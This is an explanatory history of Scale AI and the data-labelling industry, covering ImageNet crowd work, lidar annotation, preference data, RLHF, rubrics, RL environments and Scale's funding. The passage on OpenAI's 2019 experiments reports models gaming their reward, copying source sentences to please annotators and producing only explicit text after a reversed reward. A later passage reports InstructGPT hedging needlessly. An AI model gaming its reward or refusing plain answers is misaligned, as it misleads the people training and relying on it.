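# Scale AI, the data-labelling industry and Y Combinator

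## What do data-labelling companies sell, and why do AI developers buy it?

Scale AI is a San Francisco company that supplies data for training and testing artificial intelligence. People make or check much of that data by hand. Scale's customers include technology companies, carmakers working on self-driving and US government agencies (Staley, 2026, *What is Scale AI?*). Alexandr Wang started the company in 2016, aged 19, after leaving the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In its first year Scale went through Y Combinator, an accelerator (a programme that gives very young companies money, advice and introductions in return for a small stake). In 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, bought 49% of Scale.

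Scale is a data vendor, a company that sells human-made or human-checked data to developers of AI models. Many of the largest orders come from AI labs, the companies that train their own general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Annotators, most of them independent contractors, label, write, rank or check the data. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, puts the industry's sales at billions of dollars a year and the valuations of its leading firms at tens of billions each. A valuation is the price of a whole company implied by what investors pay for part of it, so an investor who pays $10 million for a tenth of a firm values it at $100 million.

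The industry began with data labelling, which means marking raw data with the answers a model should learn. It now also sells simulated offices where software agents practise legal and financial work.

### Learning from labelled examples

An image-recognition model is a long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in a photograph as a grid of pixel values and outputs a probability for each category it covers, perhaps 0.5 for "wolf", 0.3 for "German shepherd" and the rest spread over the other categories. A person has already labelled this photograph "German shepherd", so the training program adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have raised the 0.3, then repeats the process with the next photograph. After enough photographs, this method, called supervised learning, usually produces a model that gives good answers on pictures nobody has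 labelled. The model learns what counts as a German shepherd entirely from the labels, and the training program adjusts the weights to fit wrong labels just as it does for right ones.

In 2007, few researchers thought the supply of labels deserved much attention. Fei-Fei Li, then a new assistant professor at Princeton, suspected that a vision system needed about a thousand pictures of German shepherds before it could recognise one at a glance (Schwarz, 2025, *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind*). To build the dataset that became ImageNet, Li set out to collect about that many pictures for each of the thousands of nouns in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning.

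When Li's team searched the web for pictures of mammals, on average only 26% of the images returned for a category showed the right animal, according to Li (2010), in *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*. The share was 80% for the bottlenose dolphin and 1% for the fanaloka, a small carnivore from Madagascar, so people had to check every picture. Li and Deng (2017), in *Where have we been?*, calculate that checking 10,000 candidate images for each of 40,000 categories, with three people checking each image at two images a second, would take 600 million seconds of work, or about 19 years without sleep. The team first tried using undergraduates. It also considered having algorithms do part of the sorting, but rejected the idea because it reasoned that a dataset labelled by machines can only match the best algorithms of its time. Data-labelling vendors still use that argument to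 explain why their customers need people.

The ImageNet project hired people to check its images through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where anyone can pay strangers to do small tasks. The project had no checked images in July 2008, 3 million that December and 11 million by April 2010. About 49,000 workers in 167 countries took part.

A typical job was small and dull. In *Neglected Free Lunch* (2023), which repeated the ImageNet labelling, each job had ten pages of 48 candidate images, and the worker clicked the ones that matched a given category. The paper reports that Amazon's 20% fee on top of the workers' pay came to $4,060.80, which implies that the workers received about $20,300.

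Some workers did not read the instructions, and others misunderstood the words in them. One WordNet category called "keyboard", for example, is a board with hooks for hanging keys. Li's team therefore added a short quiz on the definition. It also had several people vote on every image, with more votes for harder categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a Burmese cat, which might need five voters, while a plain cat needs far fewer. The team set each category's threshold by having at least ten people vote on a first sample. When the researchers later checked 1,500 of the contest's test images themselves, they found five errors.

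From 2010 the team ran a yearly contest on part of this collection. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto, later known as AlexNet, won by a wide margin, and the field turned to neural networks almost at once. The contest counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the model's five best guesses. By that measure, the winning error rate fell from 28% in 2010 to about 3% a few years later. Faster processors contributed to this as well as labels. Neural networks had existed since the 1980s, but had worked only on narrow problems such as reading numbers on cheques.

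By the time Scale started, paid crowd labelling was ordinary practice in computer vision. *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (Kovashka, Russakovsky and colleagues, 2016), a long survey, covers ways to design task screens, catch bad work and choose which images to label. Mechanical Turk supplied the workers, but customers still had to provide their own quizzes, votes and checks to control quality, and a company could sell those.

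### Boxes around objects

The first product is the image label, which in its simplest form is one word per picture. Software for self-driving cars must also locate pedestrians and other objects, so for these developers the annotator draws a tight rectangle, called a bounding box, around every object of interest. The buyer receives a file that lists, for each image, the class of each object and four numbers for its box. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of a screwdriver centred at position (20, 25), 50 pixels wide and 30 high.

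Drawing a box around an object takes much longer than answering a yes-or-no question, so Russakovsky and colleagues split the work into three jobs. One worker drew a single box, a second judged whether it was tight, and a third judged whether any object still lacked one. To catch careless workers, the researchers included images with known answers in the judging jobs. On a test of ten categories, 97.9% of images had every object boxed and 99.2% of the boxes were accurate.

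Labelling can also require too many questions. Asking whether each of 200 kinds of object appears in each of 400,000 images takes 80 million questions. ImageNet's team reduced the number by asking first whether the picture contained an animal, then a mammal, then a cat, so that one "no" answered many questions. *Microsoft COCO* (2014), the paper on another large collection, describes grouping its 91 categories in a similar way. It also reports that several crowd workers together spotted more of the objects in a picture than any single expert did, so cheap labour with good checking was enough for pictures of everyday things.

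### Written demonstrations and preferences

Language models changed the kind of answers that buyers needed from labellers. A language model first learns by predicting the next word across an enormous amount of text. This makes it fluent, but it may respond to a question with more questions, as in a list on a web page. Developers then shape its behaviour through further training, called post-training, which from about 2020 created two new products for labelling companies to sell.

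One product that data-labelling companies sell is the written demonstration. An annotator receives a prompt, such as a tenant's question about how to dispute a deduction from a deposit, and writes the reply that a good assistant would give. The buyer trains a model on these pairs of prompts and replies as it would on labelled pictures, except that the label is each next word of the reply. According to Interconnects' *Futures of the data foundry business model*, an essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, by 2024 the best models wrote more reliable answers than people did on all but niche subjects, and the market for ordinary demonstrations was shrinking.

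The other is preference data, which records which of two or more model outputs a person judged better. Each record the buyer receives contains the prompt, the replies and the annotator's choice. Preference data is appealing because judging is often easier than writing. In *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different models, and asks which is better. Few people could write the ideal goldfish poem on demand, and nobody can write a formula for one, but most readers can pick between two.

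A pile of such choices is not yet something a model can train on, since each concerns only the two replies that the annotator happened to see. The lab therefore fits a second model, a reward model, which takes any prompt and reply and returns a single number, the reply's score. Write r_A and r_B for the scores of replies A and B. The fitting assumes that

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

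Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted probability that an annotator would choose A is 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)), or about 0.69. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. Adding ten points to both scores changes nothing, because the prediction depends only on the gap.

If an annotator then prefers A, the training program gives the reward model a penalty of −ln(0.69), about 0.37, and adjusts its weights to widen the gap slightly. If the annotator picks B, the penalty is −ln(0.31), about 1.17, and the adjustment is larger and narrows the gap. If ten annotators compared the two replies and seven chose A, the total penalty would be lowest at a gap of about 0.85, where the forecast is 0.7. In practice most pairs get few votes, so the reward model has to generalise from similar pairs.

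The reward model's scores then take the place of the annotators' judgments, because annotators could not read everything the language model produces in training. The lab gives the language model a large set of prompts, scores each reply with the reward model, and adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring replies more probable. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI tried it on language models in 2019 and on a larger scale in 2022.

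Most recipes add a penalty for moving too far from the model's starting behaviour, because a reward model fitted to a limited number of comparisons can give silly scores to replies unlike any that annotators saw. With a penalty of strength β, the ideal result multiplies the original probability of each reply by exp(r/β), where r is the reply's reward score, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If a model could write only A or B, started out writing each half the time, and A's score was 0.8 higher, it would end up writing A 69% of the time with β = 1 and 96% of the time with β = 0.25. The lab chooses β, and so controls how strongly the annotators' preferences change the model.

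### Rubrics and expert data

For an answer as long as a forty-page report, a rubric, which is a written list of grading criteria, gives more information than a single choice between two replies. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Brendan Foody, chief executive of the vendor Mercor, compares a rubric to the marking scheme a professor writes for an essay. One of Mercor's sample tasks is to compare the maximum total liability of two fictional oil companies under a particular statute. A rubric for it might give points for finding the right clause in the contracts and for the correct figure, but none to an answer that reaches the figure by the wrong method. The buyer receives both the question and the rubric. During training, another language model usually grades each answer criterion by criterion, and the total replaces the score that a reward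 model would give in RLHF.

Good rubrics are hard to write because the author has to foresee the many ways an answer, such as a slide deck, can succeed or fail. Mercor tests a rubric by running a model on the task ten times, scoring each attempt and then checking the scores, partly by comparing them with human reviewers' judgements of the work.

Crowd workers cannot write such criteria for law or medicine, and Foody says the market swung from cheap crowds towards professionals heading into 2024. Expert data is the trade's term for demonstrations, gradings or tasks that doctors, lawyers, engineers and other professionals write. One example is OpenAI's test set GDPval, which *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes as more than 1,000 tasks across 44 occupations, written with professionals who averaged 14 years of experience. One task is to file a tax return for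 an invented person. A buyer of this kind of work gets the request, the supporting documents and a finished return to compare with the model's. Experts can then judge which return is better, which produces preference data from annotators who are paid more than crowd workers.

Foody's case for using people here echoes the one ImageNet's founders made. He argues that a model that makes mistakes in legal memos cannot reliably list those mistakes, and that a rubric that is half wrong is useless for training. He exempts mathematics, some coding, and cases where a weaker model learns from a stronger one. Foody sells expert hours, so he has a financial interest in the claim, but the exemptions make it more credible because he concedes that cheaper methods work in some cases.

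### RL environments

The newest product is the reinforcement learning (RL) environment, a simulated workplace or program where a model learns by attempting tasks that are scored automatically. Barber and Denain, who questioned 18 people at labs and startups for the research group Epoch AI, describe a copy of the Airbnb website, filled with invented listings, where the task is to find the cheapest two-bedroom place in a given city on given dates. The model clicks and types, and a small program called the grader then compares its answer with the right one. In a coding environment, the task may be to fix a bug, and the grader runs the software's tests. A copy of a spreadsheet program may support hundreds of tasks. The buyer usually receives a self-contained software package to run on its own computers, along with the prompts and graders.

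Mercor's legal environment took more manual work. Lawyers from large firms wrote a scenario based on a real project and outlined every email, message and file that such a project would contain. Language models helped produce the documents, and Mercor loaded them into a copy of Google's office software. The lawyers then wrote questions and rubrics for grading the answers. Dagher reports that for one recent set of tasks, Mercor brought in 256 professionals, averaging nearly 13 years' experience, who spent five to ten days building simulated firms.

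Reinforcement learning works by comparing several attempts at the same task, so a model learns nothing from tasks it always fails or always passes. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Environments go out of date quickly as models improve, because a task that was too hard in spring may be too easy by autumn, and the lab then has to order harder ones.

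Foody reported that Mercor trained an open model, GLM 4.7, on 1,800 of its own tasks with about $500,000 of computing, and that the model's score on corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6%. The model also improved on some other tests, including GDPval. Mercor sells such tasks and ran the experiment itself, so it had an interest in the outcome. The result still suggests that a few thousand well-made tasks can greatly improve a model in a narrow field, though this one still got most of the questions wrong.

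### Why labs buy instead of hiring

Labs employ some of these people themselves, but demand comes in bursts. When the AI company Hugging Face bought preference data, the batches arrived weekly for six weeks. Labs also base new orders on their latest experiments, so they may need tax accountants one month and radiologists the next. A vendor with many customers can move people between projects or stop offering them work, which puts much of the burden of uneven demand on the annotators.

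Revenue can change quickly. At the event where Foody spoke, his host said that Mercor's run rate had gone from $1 billion to $2 billion in about four months. Run rate is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year, so a $2 billion run rate means roughly $167 million in a month and doesn't guarantee the same revenue the next month. Foody also said the experts worked 2.5 million hours in a single quarter, equivalent to about 4,800 people working full time. The actual number of people is much higher because most of them work part time.

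Recruitment is the advantage buyers mention first. One founder told Barber and Denain that "they have the guys", meaning that the big vendors can staff a project faster than a lab could hire. Invisible Technologies, a vendor, says in its sales material that a lab would need to recruit separately for every field, because the person who understands how a hospital gets an insurer's approval for treatment is not the person who builds coding environments. That is true, but it matters less in software and AI research, where the lab's own staff are the experts.

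AI developers also buy from these companies to avoid running an international payroll. ImageNet's workers lived in 167 countries, but the researchers dealt with one company, Amazon. A lab that hired such a workforce directly would need contracts, payments in local currency and some knowledge of labour and tax law in each country. The problem remains as the work moves to experts, because the firms that copy websites for RL environments often hire developers overseas.

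The practitioners whom Barber and Denain interviewed worried most about quality control. One founder said that finding experts is not that hard, but managing them and controlling the quality of their work is. A researcher at one of the newer AI labs wondered how to make sure contractors do the work themselves instead of pasting in a chatbot's answer. Vendors say they are good at quality control, but a speaker named Cai said in a 2026 talk, summarised by AI Engineer (2026), that labs use 20 to 30 vendors because they do not trust any single one to maintain quality as orders grow.

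The lab pays for these services through the vendor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, chiefly annotators' pay. In Foody's example, an expert spends ten hours on a task at $150 an hour, which costs the vendor $1,500. If the vendor charges $2,000, it keeps $500, a gross margin of 25%. A lab that hired the expert itself would save the $500 but would have to spend some of it on recruiters, payroll staff and checkers. Whether anything remained would depend mostly on how steadily it could keep the expert busy. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building its own human data team to reduce its reliance on vendors, so it evidently expects to save money on at least part of the work. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has hired "AI tutors" directly from the start.

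## How did Scale AI begin, and how did it win the self-driving market?

Alexandr Wang and Lucy Guo entered Y Combinator in 2016 with a plan for an app that would find good doctors and book appointments with them. They had met while working at Quora, the question-and-answer website. According to *Scale AI*, an investor research profile by Sawhney, Maini and Schultz (2025), Guo had dropped out of Carnegie Mellon University on a Thiel Fellowship, which pays young people $100,000 to leave university and build something, and had designed products at Snapchat.

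Y Combinator's directory entry, *Scale AI*, lists the company in the Summer 2016 batch, the group of startups that went through the programme together. Some accounts say Winter 2016 instead. The founders spent the summer of 2016 in the pool house of an investor's home in Portola Valley, California, sleeping on air mattresses (Goldman, 2025, *Alexandr Wang is now leading Meta's AI dream team*).

### An interface for ordering human work

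The founders soon dropped the doctor app. In *Interview with Lucy Guo the COO and Co-Founder of Scale!*, Guo told Sonny that they spent all their time phoning doctors and had none left to write software. They wished for an API (application programming interface, a set of commands through which one program sends requests to another) that would hand the calls to somebody else. Almost every company they asked had some process that people still did by hand, so they built the API.

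Y Combinator's *Scale is an API for human labor* (2016) announced the product on 26 July. A developer could add one line of code to let a program send a task to a person and get an answer back, much as it might request directions from a mapping service. The tasks were ordinary office chores. In a comment at the product's launch, preserved in David's *Scale*, Wang listed transcription, categorisation and phone calls.

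Scale's sales pitch compared it with Amazon Mechanical Turk. Wang put the share of spam there at 40%, and pointed out that customers had to do their own quality control, as ImageNet's builders had. Scale promised to vet its contractors, check their work itself and return a single answer within minutes. Jared Friedman, the Y Combinator partner who worked with the company, saw an opening because Mechanical Turk had existed for so long that nobody was starting companies to compete with it.

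Wang has since said he started Scale "to solve the data problem in AI" (Goldman, 2024, *Scale AI secures $1B funding at $14B valuation*). Sawhney and colleagues trace the idea to a camera that Wang put in a fridge to track the milk, a project that stalled for lack of training data. Both accounts may be true, but the 2016 launch material describes a much broader business. In it, Guo mentioned machine learning mainly to point out that companies were using people for tasks they claimed AI was doing. The founders seem to have found the training-data market while selling something more general.

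### The turn to self-driving

Scale AI soon moved into self-driving data. Product Hunt's page *Scale* lists the launch of an image recognition API in September 2016 and an audio transcription API that December. An API for self-driving training data followed in June 2017, and one for three-dimensional data in February 2018.

According to Cai (2023), in *How Alexandr Wang Turned An Army Of Clickworkers Into A $7.3 Billion*, the carmakers and startups working on self-driving had recorded millions of miles of driving and had far too few people to label it. To reach them, Scale's team went from booth to booth with a laptop demo at CVPR, a large computer vision conference. Guo had set up a phone to buzz for each new request, and Goldman reports that so many came in that the phone overheated and stopped working.

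Other companies had the same idea, including one at Y Combinator. In August 2016 the accelerator introduced CrowdAI, a startup that was already labelling images for self-driving companies with a mix of software and people (Y Combinator's *CrowdAI Builds Smarter Image Recognition* (2016)). Scale therefore probably owed its success less to starting early than to taking on a kind of data that most labelling firms could not handle.

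### Why laser-scanner data is hard to label

Most self-driving cars carry a lidar, a spinning scanner that fires laser pulses and times their reflections. Each turn produces a point cloud, a set of about 100,000 dots, each with a position in three dimensions. Lidar measures distance to within about two centimetres, which a camera cannot do, but people find its output hard to read.

Bernie Wang, Virginia Wu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, explained in *LATTE* (2019) why lidar scans are hard to label. The most obvious problem is low resolution. A scanner with 64 laser beams leaves vertical gaps of 0.41 degrees between its lines, or 0.36 metres at a distance of 50 metres. An adult standing that far away shows up as about five rows of dots, and a traffic pole can look much like a cyclist.

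The box itself also takes more work. An annotator can draw a rectangle on a photograph by marking two corners, but a box in a point cloud, usually called a cuboid, needs a position, length, width, height and direction. The usual format stores these as seven numbers, which the annotator sets with a mouse on a flat screen while turning the scene to see it from several sides. The scans also come in sequences. Each scan looks almost the same as the last, except that every moving object has shifted by a different amount, so an annotator who treats each scan separately repeats nearly all the work.

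*Weakly Supervised 3D Object Detection from Lidar Point Cloud* (2020) cites earlier figures of about 114 seconds to label an object by hand and 30 seconds with software assistance. nuTonomy, a self-driving company that was one of Scale's customers, released a public dataset of five and a half hours of driving with 1.4 million cuboids, described in *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019). At those speeds, labelling the cuboids would take one person about 22 years of full-time work by hand, or about six with software assistance.

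This favoured a specialist, because customers of a general marketplace such as Mechanical Turk had to write their own program for viewing and marking point clouds and teach annotators to use it. Voyage, a self-driving startup, said in a Scale AI customer story that Scale was one of the only vendors offering both camera and lidar labelling, and that with another vendor it would have had to build extra tools and train the workers. Customer stories are advertising, but Sacra, an investment research firm, also says that general-purpose vendors could not supply what these startups needed.

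Demand for labels was also recurring. Bernie Wang and colleagues point out that public datasets are not enough to build a product on, because companies use different scanners in different places. Each developer therefore had to buy its own labels.

### One order, step by step

In a sample order from *Private Docs Introduction*, part of Scale AI's developer documentation, the customer's program sends Scale a list of lidar scans from one drive and an instruction to label all cars, pedestrians and cyclists in each. The order lets annotators ignore objects more than 30 metres away, and gives the web address to which Scale should send the finished work.

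Scale's software makes the first pass. By 2019 it could label most of the objects in many images without help, according to Bloomberg's *Silicon Valley's latest unicorn is run by a 22-year-old* (2019). The Berkeley tool shows one way to do this with lidar. Object-recognition software was more mature for photographs than for lidar, so the tool runs it on the camera picture taken at the same moment. It then matches the dots in the point cloud to pixels in the picture and copies the labels across. For example, dots that fall on a van in the picture get the proposed label "van".

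An annotator then corrects the proposals, using the series of scans together with the camera and radar data. If the laser reached only the back of the van, for example, the software might draw a box one metre long, which the annotator would stretch after seeing the full-sized van in the photograph. If the software has missed a car entirely, one click on it can be enough, because a program can gather the neighbouring dots and fit a box around them. Tracking software carries the box forward to the following scans, where the annotator only needs to adjust it.

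Reviewers go over the corrected boxes, and automatic checks look for errors. Scale also tests the annotators. Sawhney and colleagues write that later versions of the product mix evaluation tasks into ordinary work and mark them as passed or failed. Project managers can add more of these tasks if they want better accuracy. ImageNet's builders had also tested annotators by mixing in images with known answers. In 2018 Index Ventures, an investor in Scale, already described "statistical confidence checks" as part of the service.

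When the work passes, Scale's system sends the type of each object, and the position and size of its box, to the callback address. The customer's program can then feed this data into training automatically.

Wang, who was selling the service, told Bloomberg that software had cut the time needed to trace every object in a photograph from hours to a couple of minutes. By hand, the task could take anywhere from ten minutes to two hours. For lidar, the timings above imply a speedup of about four times, and Bernie Wang and colleagues measured 6.2 times with their own tool. Even a fourfold speedup matters a great deal to a company whose main cost is annotators' time.

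### Customers and the worker platform

By August 2018 Scale had labelled more than 200,000 miles of driving. Its customers included Lyft, Zoox, Nuro, nuTonomy, Voyage, General Motors' Cruise and the self-driving truck company Embark. *The Next Step of AI* (Levine, 2018) also lists Pony.ai, along with Airbnb, Pinterest and the insurer Liberty Mutual, which bought labels for other purposes. Daniel Levine, a partner at the investment firm Accel, called Scale the standard for self-driving data, and Scale AI used nearly the same words. Both had an interest in saying so and neither gave a figure for its market share, but few well-known American self-driving startups are missing from the customer list.

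Cai puts Scale's revenue at just under $3 million when Index invested in August 2018. A pitch deck from June 2019 showed it on course to pass $40 million that year, with Waymo, Toyota and Honda among the customers. Apple's secretive car project brought in more than $10 million, up to a quarter of the business.

All this needed more people than Scale had, so at first it hired outsourcing agencies to supply the rest. The agencies were expensive, and Scale's gross margin fell from about 65% in early 2018 to close to 30% by the last quarter.

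Scale responded by prioritising Remotasks, a worker platform it had created in 2017. It set up more than a dozen sites in Southeast Asia and Africa to train thousands of annotators, and by mid-2019 the margin had recovered to 69%. Cheaper labour probably accounts for much of the recovery, though better software also cut the time per task. Accel counted more than 10,000 people working on Scale's tasks in August 2018, and Bloomberg counted about 30,000 a year later, compared with roughly 100 employees in San Francisco.

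Scale's website did not mention Remotasks, and the Remotasks site did not mention Scale. Early employees told Cai that the separation hid the strategy from competitors and protected the company from scrutiny. Scale said the reason was client confidentiality. As a result, someone drawing boxes around cars in Manila or Nairobi might not know which company the work was for.

### Guo's departure

Guo left in 2018, the year Forbes put both founders on its list of notable people under 30. Guo told Cai that the cause was differences over "product vision and road map", and Sawhney and colleagues quote a similar remark about culture and ambition. VnExpress' *From trading Pokémon cards to tech empire* reports that Wang fired Guo after a dispute over the company's direction. Wang declined to discuss it with Cai, so the public accounts come mostly from one side and don't make clear what the disagreement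 was about. Guo kept a stake of about 5% and later started a venture capital firm.

### The older labelling firms

Scale competed with companies that had sold crowd labour for years. CrowdFlower, which renamed itself Figure Eight in 2018, ran a general platform where customers set up their own labelling jobs and sent them to a crowd. Appen, an Australian firm with a large pool of contractors, had grown by supplying speech recordings and judgements of search results. It bought Figure Eight in 2019. The closest competitor was Mighty AI, a Seattle startup that also labelled images for self-driving developers.

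Scale's methods were less original than its marketing implied. CrowdFlower had long used hidden test questions to catch careless workers, and CrowdAI had combined software with human labellers. Scale differed more in how much of the job it took on. Customers sent raw data and received finished labels, without having to design the task screen, write the quiz or tally workers' answers. Scale also concentrated on self-driving early, built tools for lidar, and brought the workforce under its own control when the agencies became too expensive. Competitors could have done any of this, but a firm that handled speech, search results and shop catalogues had less reason to spend money on software for point clouds.

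Uber, then a Scale customer, bought the labelling company Mighty AI in June 2019. The purchase showed that a large buyer could bring labelling in-house, and it left other self-driving companies with one fewer independent supplier.

### Funding up to 2019

By Cai's account, Accel's Levine offered the founders $4.5 million and the use of a basement as an office in July 2016. Scale announced the funding, led by Accel and Y Combinator, in May 2017. Index Ventures led the next round, of $18 million, in August 2018. Index partner Mike Volpi had first heard of Scale at a board meeting of Aurora, a self-driving startup that had come to depend on Scale. He said he invested because Scale could take over data annotation for self-driving regardless of which car developers won.

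In August 2019 Founders Fund, the venture firm that Peter Thiel co-founded, led a $100 million round that valued Scale at just over $1 billion. Thiel argued, much like Volpi, that AI companies would come and go but Scale would last because it supplied the most important of them, according to Silicon Republic's *Scale AI secures $100m in Series C*. Scale compared its service to cloud computing, which had spared web companies from running their own servers.

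The $1 billion valuation looks less extravagant next to Scale's growth. The Information's *Supplier to Self-Driving Car Makers Nears Financing at $1 Billion Valuation* reports that the company was valued at $90 million a year earlier, and that its recurring revenue, meaning what customers had committed to spend over the next 12 months, had risen from $4 million to $40 million. Investors were paying about 22 times recurring revenue in 2018 and about 25 times in 2019, so nearly all of the increase in valuation came from higher sales.

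Kevin Guo, who ran the rival company Hive, thought Scale's sales were the wrong thing to value. He told Bloomberg that there were many labelling companies, all much alike, and that the real money was in building models for customers. Scale's investors replied that its tools were faster and cheaper. Hive had tried running a worker platform like Scale's Remotasks, but closed it because the margins were too thin.

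## How did language models change what Scale sold?

In 2019, when its main business was still labelling data for self-driving cars, Scale took an order from OpenAI for people to read four short pieces of text at a time and pick the best one. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used these choices to train GPT-2, OpenAI's language model at the time, with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Goldman later wrote that Scale had helped to train GPT-2 alongside the team that went on to found Anthropic. He was probably describing this project loosely, since it gave further training to a finished version of GPT-2. Its researchers included Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive.

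### Sixty thousand choices

The order worked much like an order for lidar labels. OpenAI's program sent Scale an opening text and four possible continuations, and Scale's system returned a number from 0 to 3 identifying the continuation the annotator had picked. The written instructions were only a few lines long, so the researchers added about 100 examples that they had judged themselves.

Checking the work was harder than with cars. Two people will agree that a photograph shows a van, but sensible people disagree about which of four summaries is best. OpenAI's researchers picked the same option about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. A researcher and a Scale annotator agreed only 38% to 46% of the time, depending on the task.

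Scale first taught the task to a few trusted annotators, then used the questions on which several of them agreed as hidden tests for the freelancers. OpenAI's schedule weakened this check because its researchers collected the freelancers' choices while the model trained and wanted answers fast. By the time Scale caught a careless worker, some of that worker's answers had often already been used in training.

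In the simpler half of the experiment, the model had to continue passages from books in either a happy or a vividly descriptive style. After it was trained on 5,000 human choices, annotators preferred its happy continuations to the original model's 88% of the time and its descriptive ones 86% of the time, with three annotators voting on each comparison. Raising the number of choices to 20,000 made almost no difference. The researchers also trained a model to get high scores from a program that had learned from Amazon reviews to recognise positive writing. Annotators preferred the model trained on human choices 77% of the time.

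Summarising was harder. The researchers used 60,000 choices to train models to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Annotators preferred the models' summaries to ones written by people, by 84% to 16% for news and 96% to 4% for Reddit. These margins were suspiciously large, and the researchers found that the models had mostly learned to copy, taking whole sentences from the source 98% of the time for news and 71% for Reddit. Annotators slightly preferred a "summary" that was just the opening three sentences.

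The instructions told annotators to mark down inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and a copied sentence is nearly always accurate. The researchers checked 30 news summaries and 30 Reddit summaries from each model. The model that copied got 29 of the news summaries and 26 of the Reddit ones right, compared with 19 and 8 for a model trained on human-written summaries. The researchers also suspected that some annotators simply checked for copied sentences, because that is a quick way to confirm that a summary is accurate.

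A few thousand human choices could change a language model's behaviour a great deal, but the model learned what annotators rewarded, which was not always what the researchers intended. Ziegler and colleagues thought the quality of their data had held them back, and planned to collect future data in batches so they would have time to check it. One programming mistake showed how closely the model followed its annotators. It reversed the reward while the researchers slept, and because annotators had been told to treat sexually explicit text as very bad, the model learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening.

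### Forty contractors and GPT-3

By 2022 OpenAI had GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights that wrote fluently but often failed to follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tried to fix this by hiring about 40 contractors as annotators through Scale and Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. They called the resulting models InstructGPT.

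The researchers tested candidates before choosing the 40 contractors. Candidates had to flag offensive text and rank model answers, and the researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own judgements on both tasks. Candidates also wrote replies to sensitive requests, which the researchers marked out of seven, with about six needed to pass. Once hired, the contractors could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room, which was possible because the group was small.

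The contractors produced two sets of data. The first contained example replies, called demonstrations, to about 13,000 prompts. The contractors also wrote most of these prompts, since few of OpenAI's customers were used to giving a model instructions yet. The replies were short. Based on the average lengths that Ouyang and colleagues report, the demonstrations total about 620,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or about as much text as five novels.

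For the second set, a contractor read between four and nine answers to the same prompt and ranked them. The researchers collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts. Buying rankings is efficient because ranking four answers gives the reward model six pairwise comparisons to learn from, and ranking nine gives it 36. The last stage of training used another 31,000 prompts from customers and needed no human labels.

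The contractors then compared InstructGPT with GPT-3 on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion weights, to the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times its size. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt with examples. On tasks that called for answers based only on a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The extra training took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

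The researchers also tested the value of good data more directly by training GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large public collections of language exercises, using about a million examples from each. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to these models nearly 80% of the time. Even a version of GPT-3 trained only on the roughly 13,000 demonstrations did slightly better than either of them. The researchers thought this was because public collections consist largely of exercises that a computer can mark, such as classifying a text or answering a factual question. Such tasks made up about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

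Contractors judged a model that contractors had trained, which could have biased the results. The researchers therefore hired a separate group who had supplied no training data and had not taken the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT about as strongly, but it came from the same vendors and probably shared many of the first group's habits. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, 44% were Filipino or Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three-quarters were under 35.

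InstructGPT also hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the result, and only then listed some possibilities. The researchers suspected that this was because they had told contractors to reward humility.

Ouyang and colleagues argued that, for the kind of requests OpenAI's customers sent, spending more on this sort of training would pay off better than building a larger model. That was good news for anyone selling human data, but 40 people was a small order. At $60 an hour, a high rate for this work, 40 people working full time for a year would cost about $5 million.

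### Growth, then layoffs

After 2019, Scale mostly tried to sell data services to more industries, and its plans did not yet depend on language. In August 2020 it launched Nucleus, a program that helps customers search their own datasets and find bad labels, according to Sawhney and colleagues. Fortune (2021) reported that Scale raised $155 million that December and another $325 million in April 2021 at a valuation of $7.3 billion, more than double its December valuation. The investment firms Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Tiger Global led the April round. Wang (2021), in *Scale AI’s Series E*, listed customers in finance, online shopping, transport and government. OpenAI was already a customer, according to SiliconANGLE's *Scale AI raises $325M as former top Amazon exec joins* (2021).

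The $7.3 billion valuation was about 73 times Scale's expected sales over 12 months, compared with about 25 times recurring revenue in 2019. Wang said at the time that sales had doubled in a year and that Scale was on track for $100 million over 12 months, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *Dragoneer and Greenoaks Capital Lead $325M Series E Financing of Scale AI*, a notice from the law firm that represented two of the investors. The investors evidently expected Scale to grow far beyond self-driving.

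Meanwhile, self-driving work declined. Asplund, in *Scale at $760M ARR*, an analysis for the research firm Sacra, dates the start of the decline to the middle of 2022, as investors and carmakers cut back. Uber and Lyft, both earlier customers of Scale, shut down their self-driving programmes, as did Argo AI, a startup once worth more than $7 billion. General Motors' Cruise later suspended operations.

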